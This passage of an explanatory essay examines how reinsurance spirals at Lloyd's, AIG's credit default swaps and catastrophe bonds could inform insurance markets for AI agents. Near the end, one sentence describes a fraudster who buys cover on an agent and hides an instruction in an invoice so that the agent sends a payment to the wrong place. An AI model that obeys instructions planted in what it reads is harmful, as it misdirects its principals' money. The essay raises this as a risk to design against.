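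Buying more cover doesn't help if every insurer does it, because the loss stays with whichever one runs out of cover first. With $20 million of cover each, the insurers would generate $67 million of claims and A would still lose $8 million. If only A raised its cover, to $17 million, A would lose $1 million and B would lose $8 million.

*Insurance Spirals and the London Market* (Bain, 1999) measures a market's capacity by adding up what each insurer is willing to keep. Here that is $3 million, so nobody had agreed to bear the other $7 million. If every insurer in a finite group passes its excess to another member, a circle is unavoidable, because the chain of contracts must eventually return to an insurer already on it. The chain can end only with an insurer that keeps the risk or an outsider that takes it.

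### The London spiral

At Lloyd's in the 1980s, individuals called Names put up the capital and had unlimited personal liability. They belonged to syndicates, whose professional underwriters accepted risks for them. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) reports that the number of Names grew from 6,001 in 1970 to 34,218 in 1989, after Lloyd's lowered the wealth it required of them. Underwriters needed business for the new capital, and reinsuring other reinsurers looked profitable because the mid-1980s had few disasters. Lloyd's excess-of-loss premiums rose by 201% between 1983 and 1988, compared with 61% for its premiums overall.

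A syndicate that covered other insurers' top layers wanted protection for its own. Few reinsurers outside London sold it, so the syndicate bought from other London syndicates and companies, some of which it already reinsured. Many contracts covered an insurer's whole account, so an underwriter couldn't tell that several of them covered the same oil platform.

Prices made the spiral worse. Upper layers are normally cheap because few losses reach them. But once a loss in the spiral had used up the insurers' small retentions, it passed from layer to layer almost undiminished, so the top layers were nearly as likely to pay as those below. Bain explains that underwriters who understood this could accept a lower layer, reinsure themselves in a higher one for less, and keep the difference at almost no risk. Their trades also sent more claims round the circle. Underwriters who didn't understand it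 took on huge exposures for little money. Bell notes that at a premium rate of 2%, which was not uncommon in the higher layers, a syndicate had to risk £50 million to earn £1 million.

Brokers took about 10% of the premium at each placement, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Allocation and the 'LMX spiral'*. Each extra placement therefore earned brokers more and left less money to pay claims. If every reinsurer passed on all it received, less than half of the original premium would remain after seven placements. Bain's *Moral Hazard and Guarantee Arrangements* adds that Lloyd's guaranteed its syndicates' policies, so customers had less reason to check whether a syndicate charged enough or had enough capital.

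The losses from Hurricane Alicia in 1983 were an early warning. Bell describes a reinsurer outside the spiral that knew 82% of its final loss four months after the storm. The recorded loss of a leading reinsurer inside the spiral grew fortyfold over the next four years.

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The insured loss was about $1.4 billion. Within the spiral, that loss led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 policies, and the claims totaled about $15 billion gross. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, Hurricane Hugo and an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plant followed in 1989, and a severe European windstorm in January 1990.

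Circulating claims changed who bore the net loss but not its size, since one reinsurer's payment is another's recovery. Bain models 200 insurers sharing the cover for an oil rig. Each keeps $1 million and reinsures the rest mainly within the group. Fifty of them buy less reinsurance than the other 150 but still sell cover in the highest layers, and outside reinsurers take part only in the lowest. A loss of $300 million produces $600 million of claims. A loss $1 million larger exhausts the fifty insurers' cover and takes total claims above $1.3 billion. Those fifty then bear every further dollar until the loss reaches $550 million. By then each of them has lost $6 million, and each of the other 150 has lost $1 million.

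Losses in London were similarly concentrated. Bell reports that an official inquiry identified 87 Lloyd's syndicates heavily involved in this business. The 14 worst performers accounted for 91% of the group's losses in 1988 and 81% in 1989.

### Who was ruined

Many of the Names had little idea what their syndicates were doing. The Independent's *Law Report* (1994) describes a suit by 3,095 Names over four syndicates run by the Gooda Walker agency. *A key round to the names* (Coyle, 1994) reports that one of these, syndicate 298, had lost £332.5 million by the end of 1993.

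The defendants argued that the Names had accepted unlimited liability and that nobody could have foreseen such a run of disasters. There was some bad luck. Bain cites an actuary who put the chance of losses worse than those of 1989 at 1 in 125. But Mr Justice Phillips ruled for the Names in October 1994, because the exposure was "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk". He compared the spiral to a game of pass the parcel. The Names' lawyers estimated the damages at £504 million.

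The ruling suggests that competent underwriters could have avoided much of the damage, and at least one did. Bell notes that a marine syndicate led by Tony Berry, a prominent underwriter in the same market, made profits from 1983 until 1998. The official inquiry found poor underwriting and weak supervision but no conspiracy.

About 4,000 Names went bankrupt in the wider Lloyd's crisis. The spiral doesn't account for all of these bankruptcies, because asbestos and pollution claims also contributed.

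### Finding and breaking a circle

An insurer can ask its reinsurers who reinsures them, and follow each chain to the firm that finally keeps the risk. In the ring, A would discover that it was its own reinsurer. If the three cancelled C's contract with A, the same $10 million loss would cost A and B $1 million each and C $8 million. This wouldn't spread the loss any better, but C would know in advance that the risk stopped with it and could charge for the risk or refuse it.

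Some loops of contracts are harmless, though. In Bain's example, European reinsurers pass some of their storm risk to Japanese reinsurers and take Japanese storm risk in return. Both sides gain, because a storm in Europe doesn't make one in Japan more likely. The loop becomes harmful when the Japanese reinsurers pass the European risk back. Two insurers that cover agents on different base models could make a similar exchange if each contract excluded losses that started with the buyer's own reinsurance customers.

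Regulators could also require every insurer to keep a share of each reinsured layer. The next table applies this rule to the ring.

| Share of the layer each insurer keeps | Total claims | What A expects to lose | What A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $29.3 million | $1.9 million | $6.8 million |
| 50% | $16.6 million | $5.5 million | $5.9 million |

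A share of 10% became normal in part of the London market after Hurricane Hugo. In the ring, a 10% share would leave most of the problem unsolved. A share of 50% nearly removes the surprise but gives A much less protection.

Limits on cover cause much of the harm. Suppose each insurer instead passed 90% of every loss to the next insurer in the circle under a proportional contract with no limit. Total claims would reach $100 million, but A would lose only $3.7 million, B $3.3 million and C $3 million, because each insurer would keep a tenth of each claim and none would run out of cover. A market can therefore have very large gross claims and still spread the loss fairly evenly, if its members can pay.

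Klages-Mundt and Minca found a similar contrast in simulations of 2,609 US insurers and reinsurers. Across 100 simulated disasters, excess-of-loss networks consistently produced more failed firms and more unpaid claims than proportional ones. A 2.5% change in contract terms could shift a firm's result by as much as its entire capital. They took the 2012 premium payments between firms from regulatory data but had to estimate the contract terms. They also held premiums and capital fixed, although firms would probably adjust both under different contracts.

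### Computing who owes what

Once a loss has occurred, somebody has to work out all the claims together. In Klages-Mundt and Minca's method, the amount a reinsurer owes on a contract is

ℓ = min(*c*, max(0, γ × (*g* − *d*))),

where *g* is the total of all claims on the insurer that bought the cover, *d* is its retention, γ is the share that the contract covers and *c* is the most it pays. Since *g* includes claims from other reinsurers, the calculation starts with every ℓ at zero and repeats until nothing changes. For the ring it gives $9 million, $8 million and $7 million.

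Starting from zero keeps out invented claims. Suppose all three insurers have used up their retentions but still have cover left. C could bill A for a fictitious $1 million, A would bill B, and B would bill C, so each bill would appear to have a valid claim behind it. The bills cancel out if all three insurers can pay, but if one can't, the bills can shift money from one creditor to another.

An analyst can use the same mathematics to detect a circle before any loss occurs. For contracts with no limits, the analyst can build a matrix showing what share of a claim on each contract passes to every other one. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, a claim shrinks as it circulates. In the ring, the eigenvalue is 1, which indicates a full circle. Keeping 10% of each layer lowers it to 0.9, which is still high enough to be a warning, as the table shows. Klages-Mundt and Minca point out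 that finding the contracts responsible can be much harder, because several harmless-looking loops may combine into a full circle.

The remaining step is to compute what each firm can pay. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard method in 2001. A firm pays its debts in full if its own money and receipts cover them. Otherwise, it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each. Because each firm's receipts depend on the others' payments, the method solves for all the payments at once.

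Suppose each insurer in the ring has $5 million. They hold $15 million between them, more than the original loss, but the outcome depends on who has priority:

| Rule | A's customers receive | A has left | B has left | C has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's creditors rank equally | $8.2 million | $0 | $4 million | $2.8 million |
| Insurers net their claims first | $7 million | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
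| A's customers rank first | $10 million | $0 | $4 million | $1 million |

Netting means cancelling debts that run in a circle. It reduces the payments between insurers from $24 million to $3 million, which saves cash and time. But it settles C's claim on A in full before A's customers receive anything. The operators of a market that nets claims should therefore check that customers don't receive less as a result.

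Netting also requires agreement on which claims are valid. Equitas, the company that took over Lloyd's old liabilities, found that some claims from the Exxon Valdez spill and from aircraft lost in Kuwait should never have entered the spiral. Bell reports that by then the invalid claims were so mixed with the valid ones that payments stopped for nearly a decade. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the reinsurer R&Q demanded proof for each contract, while Equitas wanted to use an actuarial model. A court allowed the model in 2009.

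Insurers could avoid most of this by following Borch and pooling all their losses. If A, B and C agreed to split the total equally, each would pay $3.3 million, and no claim could return to an insurer that had already passed it on. But they would have to share their accounts with one another, and each would bear only a third of the cost of its own carelessness.

### If agents write the contracts

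Nobody has yet observed a market in which insurer agents reinsure one another, so what follows is inference from London and from network models.

Agents could probably build a spiral much faster than people did. An agent told to reduce its retained risk at the lowest price would buy from the cheapest seller, and it might find underpriced upper layers within seconds. No agent would have to be careless or dishonest, since each would see only its own contracts. Software might also charge far less than a 10% brokerage, which would make longer chains worthwhile.

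Fast settlement could be dangerous too. When Lloyd's required syndicates to pay claims within 7 days, the syndicates typically waited about 28 days to recover money from their own reinsurers, and some ran out of cash. Agents that pay instantly but recover slowly would have the same problem. A marketplace could collect a day's reinsurance claims and clear them together, and pay customers from a separate fund in the meantime.

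Software also has an advantage London lacked. Klages-Mundt and Minca report that firms largely pass on claims by hand, and that some reinsurance contracts leave terms to be agreed later. A contract that runs as software needs exact terms from the start. Before accepting each new contract, a shared register could therefore simulate a large loss and reject the contract if the loss came back to an insurer that had supposedly passed it on.

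Like a register of operators' policies, this register would have to include every contract and identify each agent's owner. Otherwise, A could unknowingly buy cover from a second agent owned by C. It would also have to record which base models each insurer covers, to identify chains of reinsurance that end at an insurer exposed to the same failure.

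## Making sure the insurer can pay: the credit default swaps of 2008

When a chain of reinsurance ends at one insurer, everyone else in the chain depends on that insurer having money when claims arrive. American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurance companies, had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of mortgage debt through credit default swaps. In September 2008 it ran short of cash, before most of that debt had defaulted.

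### How a swap differs from a policy

The buyer of a credit default swap pays regular premiums, and the seller pays the buyer if a named debt defaults. Suppose a bank owns a $10 million bond and pays a seller 1% of that amount ($100,000) each year. If the borrower defaults and the bond is then worth $4 million, the seller pays the bank the missing $6 million, as an insurer of the bond would.

But the buyer of a swap doesn't have to own the debt. Stephens and Thompson (2011), in *CDS as Insurance*, distinguish buyers who want protection from buyers who are only betting on a default. They cite figures from the rating agency Fitch suggesting that roughly half of buyers were betting.

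Unlike ordinary insurance, under which the insurer owes nothing until a loss occurs, many swaps also require the seller to hand over collateral when the market value of the debt falls. If the bond's price drops to $8 million, the seller may have to post $2 million at once, even though the borrower hasn't missed a payment.

Insurers must set aside reserves for future claims, but sellers of swaps didn't have to, because US law barred state insurance regulators from supervising them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that if regulators had treated swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves, and it couldn't have agreed to post collateral or sold protection to speculators (Insurance Journal, 2011).

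### What AIG sold

AIG sold its swaps through a unit called AIG Financial Products, whose main selling point was its parent's AAA credit rating. Buyers trusted the rating enough to ask for no collateral at the start, although they asked lower-rated sellers for it, according to *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report by SIGTARP, the watchdog for the government's rescue programme.

The largest group of buyers was European banks that wanted to hold less capital. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains that a swap from AIG could cut a bank's required capital from 8% of an asset's value to 1.6%. These swaps did little damage. The ruinous swaps covered collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which are bundles of other securities, in this case mostly mortgage bonds. A CDO's investors are divided into layers called tranches, which are paid from the top down and absorb losses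 from the bottom up. AIG guaranteed the top layer, called the "super-senior" tranche. If that tranche began above the first 20% of losses in a $1 billion CDO, the other investors had to lose $200 million before AIG owed anything for defaults.

AIG sold protection on $54 billion of super-senior tranches in 2004 and 2005, up from $2 billion in 2003, and by the end of 2007 it was guaranteeing about $78 billion. It charged around 0.12% a year, or about $94 million a year on the full amount. That is very little for guaranteeing so much debt unless a claim is almost impossible.

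### Why the models showed almost no losses

AIG's managers believed a claim was almost impossible. Forster (2010), an executive at the unit, told the inquiry that AIG used a model built by the economist Gary Gorton. The model took the ratings of the bonds inside a CDO, lowered some as a precaution, and estimated defaults in a recession worse than any since the Second World War. AIG sold protection only against losses above the resulting estimate plus a further cushion. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that the unit was 99.85% confident it would suffer no losses.

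The ratings depended on an assumption that bonds from different regions wouldn't fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 20 fail is about one in 50 million. If they fail only all together, in the same housing slump, the chance is one in 20. Lowering a few ratings doesn't correct that kind of error. When house prices fell across the country, the bonds turned out to be highly correlated.

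The model also estimated defaults, but AIG's contracts required the company to post cash when prices fell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the unit had made no provision for such declines. In August 2007 its head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could hardly imagine a scenario that would "see us losing one dollar in any of those transactions" (quoted by the Lowy Institute).

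AIG had already decided to stop covering subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), as Cassano (2010) told the inquiry. But the swaps it had sold would run for years, and it had hedged very few of them.

### The calls for cash

Goldman Sachs, AIG's biggest customer for these swaps, first asked for collateral in July 2007. The two firms argued for months about what the CDOs were worth, because few of them were trading. That December, AIG told investors that its swaps had lost an estimated $1.5 billion. One of the calculations behind that figure included two adjustments that reduced the estimated loss by about $4.3 billion, according to the inquiry document *AIG Statement Summary* (2010).

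AIG was making a similar bet through its life insurers, which lent their bonds to other firms and received cash as security. An insurer would normally keep such cash in safe short-term assets, because borrowers can return the bonds and ask for it back at short notice. AIG put much of it into mortgage securities. By June 2008, the $75 billion it had invested this way was worth $59.5 billion. The fall in mortgage prices led the borrowers to start asking for their cash back and the swap customers to ask for more collateral at the same time.

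The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* describes the last few days. On Friday, September 12, AIG owned more than $1 trillion of assets but had only about $9 billion in cash it could use, because regulators wouldn't let it drain its insurance subsidiaries. Swap customers had asked for $23.4 billion, of which AIG had paid $18.9 billion. On Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the three main rating agencies cut AIG's rating by two or three notches. Under the contracts, the downgrades alone entitled customers to another $13 billion. A group of banks that might have lent AIG money decided to protect themselves instead. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered $85 billion, secured on most of what AIG owned.

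That wasn't enough, and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury authorized a total of $182.3 billion in aid, according to the GAO, which audits the federal government. The government eventually got back about $23 billion more than it had paid out. The Congressional Research Service cautions that cash totals leave out the full economic cost, which includes the risk taxpayers took.

### A shortage of cash or real losses

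Cassano later claimed that AIG would have realized few if any losses on its swaps if it had kept them. Lewis (2010), AIG's chief risk officer, likewise told the inquiry that the swaps had caused a shortage of cash. In this view, panic had pushed CDO prices far below what the CDOs would eventually repay, and a company with enough cash could have waited.

McDonald and Paulson found that many of the securities were later written down, which is enough to reject the strong claim that all of them would pay in full. AIG lost more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion on securities lending. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had problems with both liquidity and solvency, and that the lending losses threatened the solvency of its life insurers.

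The Federal Reserve's profit on the CDOs doesn't support Cassano, because an investor who buys debt at 44 cents on the dollar can make a good profit even if it is never repaid in full. In late 2008 a company that the New York Fed set up paid AIG's customers about $27 billion for CDOs with a face value of about $62 billion. The customers also kept about $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already posted.

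The dispute also has limited importance for AIG's customers. AIG had promised them cash when prices fell, so it owed them that cash in September 2008 whether or not prices later recovered.

### The bond insurers

MBIA and Ambac were bond insurers, which promise investors that a bond's payments will arrive. They had guaranteed many of the same kinds of CDO, but they failed in a different way. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that insurance rules forbade them to pay before an actual loss, so their customers couldn't demand billions in collateral when prices fell.

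That rule gave them time but no additional money. Both companies lost their AAA ratings during 2008, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Most of the bonds they insured were municipal bonds, issued by towns and states that had nothing to do with subprime mortgages. Many of these bonds had high ratings because of the guarantee, so they lost value even though the towns kept paying. An insurer agent could do similar harm. If 5,000 agents need its proof of cover to get work, they may all lose jobs on the day clients stop trusting the insurer, even if none of them has made a mistake.

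Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the inquiry, argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its swaps and "appears to have been an outlier", as ThinkAdvisor (2011) reports. No other seller collapsed as suddenly, but this looks more like a weakness of the business than one firm's bad luck, because several sellers had relied on the same mistaken view of mortgages. Stephens and Thompson list the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA and the smaller guarantor ACA with AIG among sellers that "did not provide true insurance".

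### How an insurer can become careless

Moral hazard usually means that the insured takes less care. *Counterparty Risk in Financial Contracts* (Thompson, 2010) shows that the insurer can create moral hazard too, because it decides how to invest after it has sold a policy, and the customer can't control that choice. An earlier version, *Counterparty Risk in Insurance Contracts* (Thompson, 2007), explains that an insurer that thinks a claim is unlikely will prefer assets that earn more but may not be available when it needs them.

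Suppose an insurer agent has a $1 million stake. It can keep the money in cash, or lend it out for an extra 6% a year, which is $15,000 a quarter. If large claims arrive while the money is out on loan, the insurer can't pay and loses its future business, worth $500,000. If *p* is the chance of large claims in a quarter, lending pays when

(1 − *p*) × $15,000 > *p* × $500,000,

which holds for any *p* below about 2.9%. An insurer that believes the chance is 1% will lend the money out. Its customers would prefer that it didn't, but they don't get the extra $15,000.

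This choice can give customers a reason to be honest about their own risk, and Thompson proves that this reason can be enough without any costly signal. Suppose an operator knows that its agent has a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss. If it tells the insurer 1%, it pays a premium of $100 instead of $500, but the insurer then sees no need to keep cash ready. If a share *f* of the claim would go unpaid as a result, the lie costs the operator $100 in premium and $500*f* in expected losses. In this example, honesty is cheaper only if the insurer would leave more than 80% of the claim unpaid.

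Thompson finds that buying from several insurers can worsen the problem and may not make payment any safer, presumably because each insurer has less reason to prepare for a claim that is a small part of its business.

In Stephens and Thompson's model, competition makes otherwise stable insurers less stable, because they have to cut their prices to match weaker rivals. Speculators choose the weaker sellers because they are more willing than buyers who own the debt to accept a poor guarantee for a low price. If the seller fails, a speculator loses only the winnings from a bet, while a buyer who owns the debt is left with a loss on it. A marketplace that ranks insurer agents by price would encourage the same price cutting unless it also showed buyers how well each agent could pay claims.

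### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the risk that a company becomes less able to pay just as it comes to owe more. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) divides it into two types. The risk is "general" when it comes from market-wide factors, such as interest rates, and "specific" when it comes from the nature of the deal itself. In an example of specific risk from the glossary entry *Wrong-way risk (WWR)*, a company posts its own bonds as collateral, and the bonds lose their value when the company fails.

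Suppose the insurer agent with the $1 million stake has sold 5,000 policies of $10,000 each, for a total of $50 million of cover. At a failure rate of 1% a quarter, it expects $0.5 million of claims and has collected that much in premiums. Then researchers find a flaw in the base model that most of the insured agents use, and the estimated failure rate rises to 5%. Expected claims rise to $2.5 million, although no one has filed a claim yet.

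| | 1% failure rate | 5%, stake keeps its value | 5%, stake loses half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Premiums and stake | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Share of expected claims the insurer can pay | All | 60% | 40% |

The insurer can't expect to pay every claim once the failure rate passes 3%. If it counts only the claims it has received, as AIG in effect did, it will still report a profit.

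The last column shows wrong-way risk. The stake might be a crypto token issued by the agents' own marketplace, and a flaw that makes agents unreliable would also reduce demand for the token. The same problem arises if the insurer's main protection is a reinsurer that covers agents on the same base model. The marketplace can easily reduce the risk from the token by requiring stakes in dollars or short-term government debt, or by counting a token at only a fraction of its price.

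### What each remedy costs

The surest remedy is full collateral, where the insurer locks up the whole $10,000 for each policy. Other remedies tie up much less money. The table uses the 8% annual cost of capital from the earlier calculations. The margin covers a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5%. The clearing house has five insurers of this size, each putting $250,000 into a common fund.

| Remedy | Money locked up per policy | Cost per policy per quarter | Main weakness |
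|---|---|---|---|
| Full collateral | $10,000 | $200 | Cover costs more than most operators would pay |
| Margin | $400 | $8 | Too small for a sudden shared failure |
| Clearing house fund | $50 | $1 | Too small if several members fail together |
| Exposure reporting | Nothing | Little | Adds no money to pay claims |

With full collateral, a policy would cost about $300 a quarter, including the $100 fair premium. The cautious operator in the earlier examples would pay at most $138.

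Margin is collateral that changes with the estimated risk. Variation margin tracks the contract's current value, and initial margin is an extra amount to cover losses that might occur before the next payment. In the example, initial margin of $400 per policy comes to $2 million, so an insurer with a $1 million stake could sell only $25 million of cover. Such a limit would have helped at AIG, which posted no collateral at the start and then owed billions when it was weakest. When contracts require margin only after a downgrade, an insurer is almost certain to face large demands when it is least able to meet them. An insurer agent whose collateral requirement depends on a reputation score would face the same sudden demand if its score dropped.

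Margin works best when bad news arrives gradually. If a faulty update makes half of the 5,000 agents fail in one afternoon, claims total $25 million, and $2.5 million in margin and premiums covers only a tenth of them. The insurer can prepare for that only by already holding enough capital or by limiting how much it promises to pay.

Margin can also move a shortage from one customer to another. Suppose only half of the customers have the right to call for margin. When the failure rate reaches 5%, they collect their full $1.25 million of expected claims. That leaves $250,000 for the $1.25 million owed to the rest, who can expect to receive 20% of their claims. The marketplace should therefore give the right to all customers or to none.

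A central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It collects margin and default fund contributions from its members. Customers then depend on the clearing house instead of on one insurer. In the example, if a single insurer falls $1 million short, the $1.25 million fund can make up the difference. If the flaw affects all five insurers' customers, the shortage is $5 million and the fund covers a quarter of it. Clearing therefore protects customers well from one badly run insurer, but much less well from a flaw in a shared base model. It also gives customers less reason to care which insurer they choose, as Lloyd's guarantee of its syndicates' policies did, so the clearing house would have to check its members itself.

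Reporting is much cheaper, but the AIG case shows that publishing the numbers isn't enough. AIG's annual reports gave the dollar amount of its swaps. Its federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, still decided in July 2007 that the risk was too small to measure, a week before Goldman's first demand for collateral. A former head of the agency told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" what AIG's liability was. The GAO draws the lesson that regulators should watch for disputes over collateral and test how trouble at one firm would affect others. A marketplace for agent insurance could do both automatically, and a growing number of disputed margin calls would be an early sign that an insurer's own estimates are wrong.

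Banks have still had trouble with this since 2008. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021 after borrowing from several banks, none of which could see how much the firm owed the others. The banks lost more than $10 billion, and the collapse was one reason the Basel Committee issued new guidance on such risks, according to Investment Executive.

A customer can also buy protection against its insurer's default. Goldman Sachs says it spent over $100 million on such protection against AIG because AIG hadn't posted enough collateral. A bank can afford that, but it makes little sense for an operator with a $10,000 policy.

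### Where agents differ from mortgages

An insurer agent could end its commitments much sooner than AIG could. If it sells one-week policies, a rise in the quarterly failure rate from 1% to 5% raises the expected claims on its current policies from about $38,000 to $192,000. A $1 million stake can absorb that, and the insurer can charge more the following week. Short policies are probably the best protection available to such an insurer, though they push part of the risk back to operators, who may find that cover is expensive or unavailable when they most want it. They also don't protect the insurer against a failure that strikes within the week.

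Margin would be harder to calculate than it was in 2008. Goldman and AIG disagreed about the prices of CDOs, but CDOs did sometimes trade. Nobody trades an agent's future mistakes, so the two sides would have to agree on a test or a formula in advance. An error in that formula would affect every insurer that used it.

Selling protection to people who have no stake in the loss is also more dangerous when it covers an agent. Someone who bets on a mortgage default usually can't make thousands of homeowners stop paying. But if anyone can buy $10,000 of cover on an agent for $100, a fraudster can buy it, hide an instruction in an invoice that the agent will read, and collect when the agent sends the payment to the wrong place. Insurance law has long required buyers to have something to lose, and that rule is more important in a marketplace for agents than in most others.

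The mortgage failures damaged AIG's finances but not its staff's ability to read a contract. If an insurer agent runs on the same base model as the agents it covers, a faulty update to that model can damage both its finances and its judgement. It might then keep selling underpriced policies during the failure or reject valid claims. A marketplace could reduce this danger by using separate software with fixed rules to stop new sales whenever expected claims exceed the insurer's funds.

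## Moving the worst losses outside the pool: catastrophe bonds and public backstops

AIG had to find cash after its customers were entitled to it. With a catastrophe bond, investors hand over the full amount in advance, so the insured party doesn't depend on anyone raising money in a crisis. Investors outside the pool also bear the loss, which keeps it from coming back through a chain of reinsurers. Some governments back private insurers against losses that investors won't take.

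### How a catastrophe bond works

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for an association of insurance companies, traces catastrophe bonds to the 1990s, when a hurricane and an earthquake left US insurers short of reinsurance. Suppose the pool of 1,000 agents on one base model were to use such a bond. A shared failure would cost the pool about $5 million, and it has $1 million of its own.

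1. The pool, as sponsor, signs a reinsurance contract with a special-purpose company that exists only for this deal.
2. The company sells $4 million of bonds to investors and puts the proceeds in safe short-term assets. This money is the collateral.
3. The pool pays the company a regular premium. The company passes it on to the investors along with the interest on the collateral, and the two together make up the bond's coupon.
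4. If an event meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, the company pays the pool from the collateral and the investors lose that much of their principal.
5. If no such event happens before the bond matures, usually after about three years, the investors get their principal back.

Most catastrophe bonds pay out only once. The pool has an 11% chance of a shared failure within three years, and after a full payout it would have no cover until it sold a new bond.

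The arrangement depends on the collateral keeping its value. In 2008, four catastrophe bonds relied on Lehman Brothers to make up any fall in their collateral's value. When Lehman failed, some of the collateral turned out to be worth much less than the principal, and investors lost money even though no insured disaster had occurred. Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, note that the special-purpose companies now buy highly rated securities, which makes such losses less of a concern. The collateral for a bond covering AI agents would also have to exclude AI companies' debt, which could lose value in the same failure that triggers the bond (wrong-way risk).

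### What makes a bond pay

It is difficult to design a trigger that follows the sponsor's losses closely and is also hard for the sponsor to influence. Moral hazard here means that the sponsor can affect the payout, and basis risk means that the payout may differ from the sponsor's actual loss. The table follows Ery and Koch's comparison and adds a version for agents.

| Trigger | What it measures | Moral hazard | Basis risk | Version for agents |
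|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | Highest | Lowest | Claims the pool has paid |
| Industry loss | Losses of all insurers | Low, unless the sponsor is a large part of the market | Moderate | Claims at every insurer of agents |
| Modelled loss | A computer model's estimate of the loss | Fairly low | Moderate, and the model may be wrong | An estimate from the incident and the member list |
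| Parametric | Physical features of the event | Lowest | Highest | Hours of outage at the provider |

With an indemnity trigger, an insurer might misreport its losses or sell more policies in the region the bond covers. A pool of agents could similarly admit more members that run on the same base model after selling its bond. Existing bond contracts limit this kind of growth, and a pool's contract could cap the number of members per model. Sponsors generally prefer indemnity triggers anyway because they want the payout to match their losses.

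Ery and Koch propose a compromise for German windstorms. Their trigger combines public wind-speed records with the value of insured property in each place and a formula for wind damage. Investors and sponsors can both recompute the result. A bond for agents could copy this by multiplying the number of agents on a failed model version by an agreed loss per agent. Ery and Koch could fit their formula to losses from past storms, but no comparable record exists for base-model failures.

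### One bond, two hurricanes

In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond for Jamaica with a parametric trigger. The bond would pay Jamaica if a storm's central pressure was below a set level as it crossed certain boxes on a map, since lower pressure generally means a stronger hurricane.

Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica that July. The government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) describes the complaints that followed. According to Meenan, in the same article, the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

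Meenan argues that the trigger nevertheless worked as intended. Beryl was about the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy, while the bond was meant for storms expected about once in 42 years. Jamaica also had a credit line and other insurance for smaller disasters, which together exceeded Beryl's estimated cost to the government of $85 million to $200 million. This is a good reply to the claim that Jamaica should have been paid, but it is still a problem that a slightly different storm path would have raised the payout from nothing to $45 million.

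Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 and triggered the full $150 million payout. An outside calculation agent determined this from the storm's path and pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). The agent confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, and Jamaica had the money by December.

Investors returned to Jamaica's catastrophe bonds after losing all the money they had put into the previous one. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that 25 investors bought a new $200 million bond in May 2026, up from 15 for the previous bond. Jamaica therefore had cover again before the next hurricane season. AI agents can fail at any time of year, so a pool would be exposed while it arranged a replacement.

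### Cyber bonds and a faulty update

Cyber bonds are closer to what a pool of agents would need. The insurer Beazley sold the first in 2023, and by December 2024 insurers had issued about $800 million of them, less than 2% of the catastrophe bond market. Most have indemnity triggers, but a $13.75 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re pays according to how long major US cloud regions are down.

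In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This resembles a bad base-model update much more than a hurricane does, because one supplier's mistake reached many customers at once. Beazley's catastrophe bonds lost nothing. According to the trade publication Artemis, analysts put Beazley's loss at $80 million to $120 million, and the bonds were thought to pay out only if losses exceeded $500 million.

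The outage therefore tested the contracts' wording more than their ability to pay. Pain reports that some investors hadn't realized that accidents might be covered as well as attacks. Artemis reported that the broker Aon also expected questions about whether such bonds covered accidents. A bond for agents would need to state in advance whether it covers accidents, because a flawed model update involves no attacker.

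### What a bond would cost the pool

A shared failure with a 1% chance per quarter has a 3.9% chance per year. The expected loss on the $4 million bond is therefore about $158,000 a year. If investors want two and a half times the expected loss, the pool pays about $394,000 a year, almost as much as the $400,000 it collects in fair premiums from all its members.

The bond also pays claims that the pool would otherwise have to pay. With this saving and the cost of the pool's own $1 million included, each member would pay about $179 a quarter. That is less than the $200 for full cover from the pool's own fund, but more than the cautious operator's limit of $138.

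Two and a half times expected loss may also be too low. Jamaica's 2026 bond pays 6.75% a year above the interest on its collateral, which is 2.7 times its expected loss of 2.48%, but investors have decades of Atlantic storm records. Four cyber bonds from late 2023 paid between 9.25% and 13%, and Pain puts the average for early cyber bonds at more than eight times expected loss. At eight times, the pool's bond would cost $1.26 million a year.

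A $4 million bond would also be too small to justify the cost of arranging it. Jamaica expects a grant to help with these costs even for its $200 million bond. Several pools would probably have to share a bond, and they might need a conventional insurer to sponsor it. According to the actuary Xuan You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, Bermuda's rules govern about 85% of this market and let special-purpose companies deal only with highly rated insurers, government pools and other approved buyers. In January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed opening parametric deals to sophisticated companies as well.

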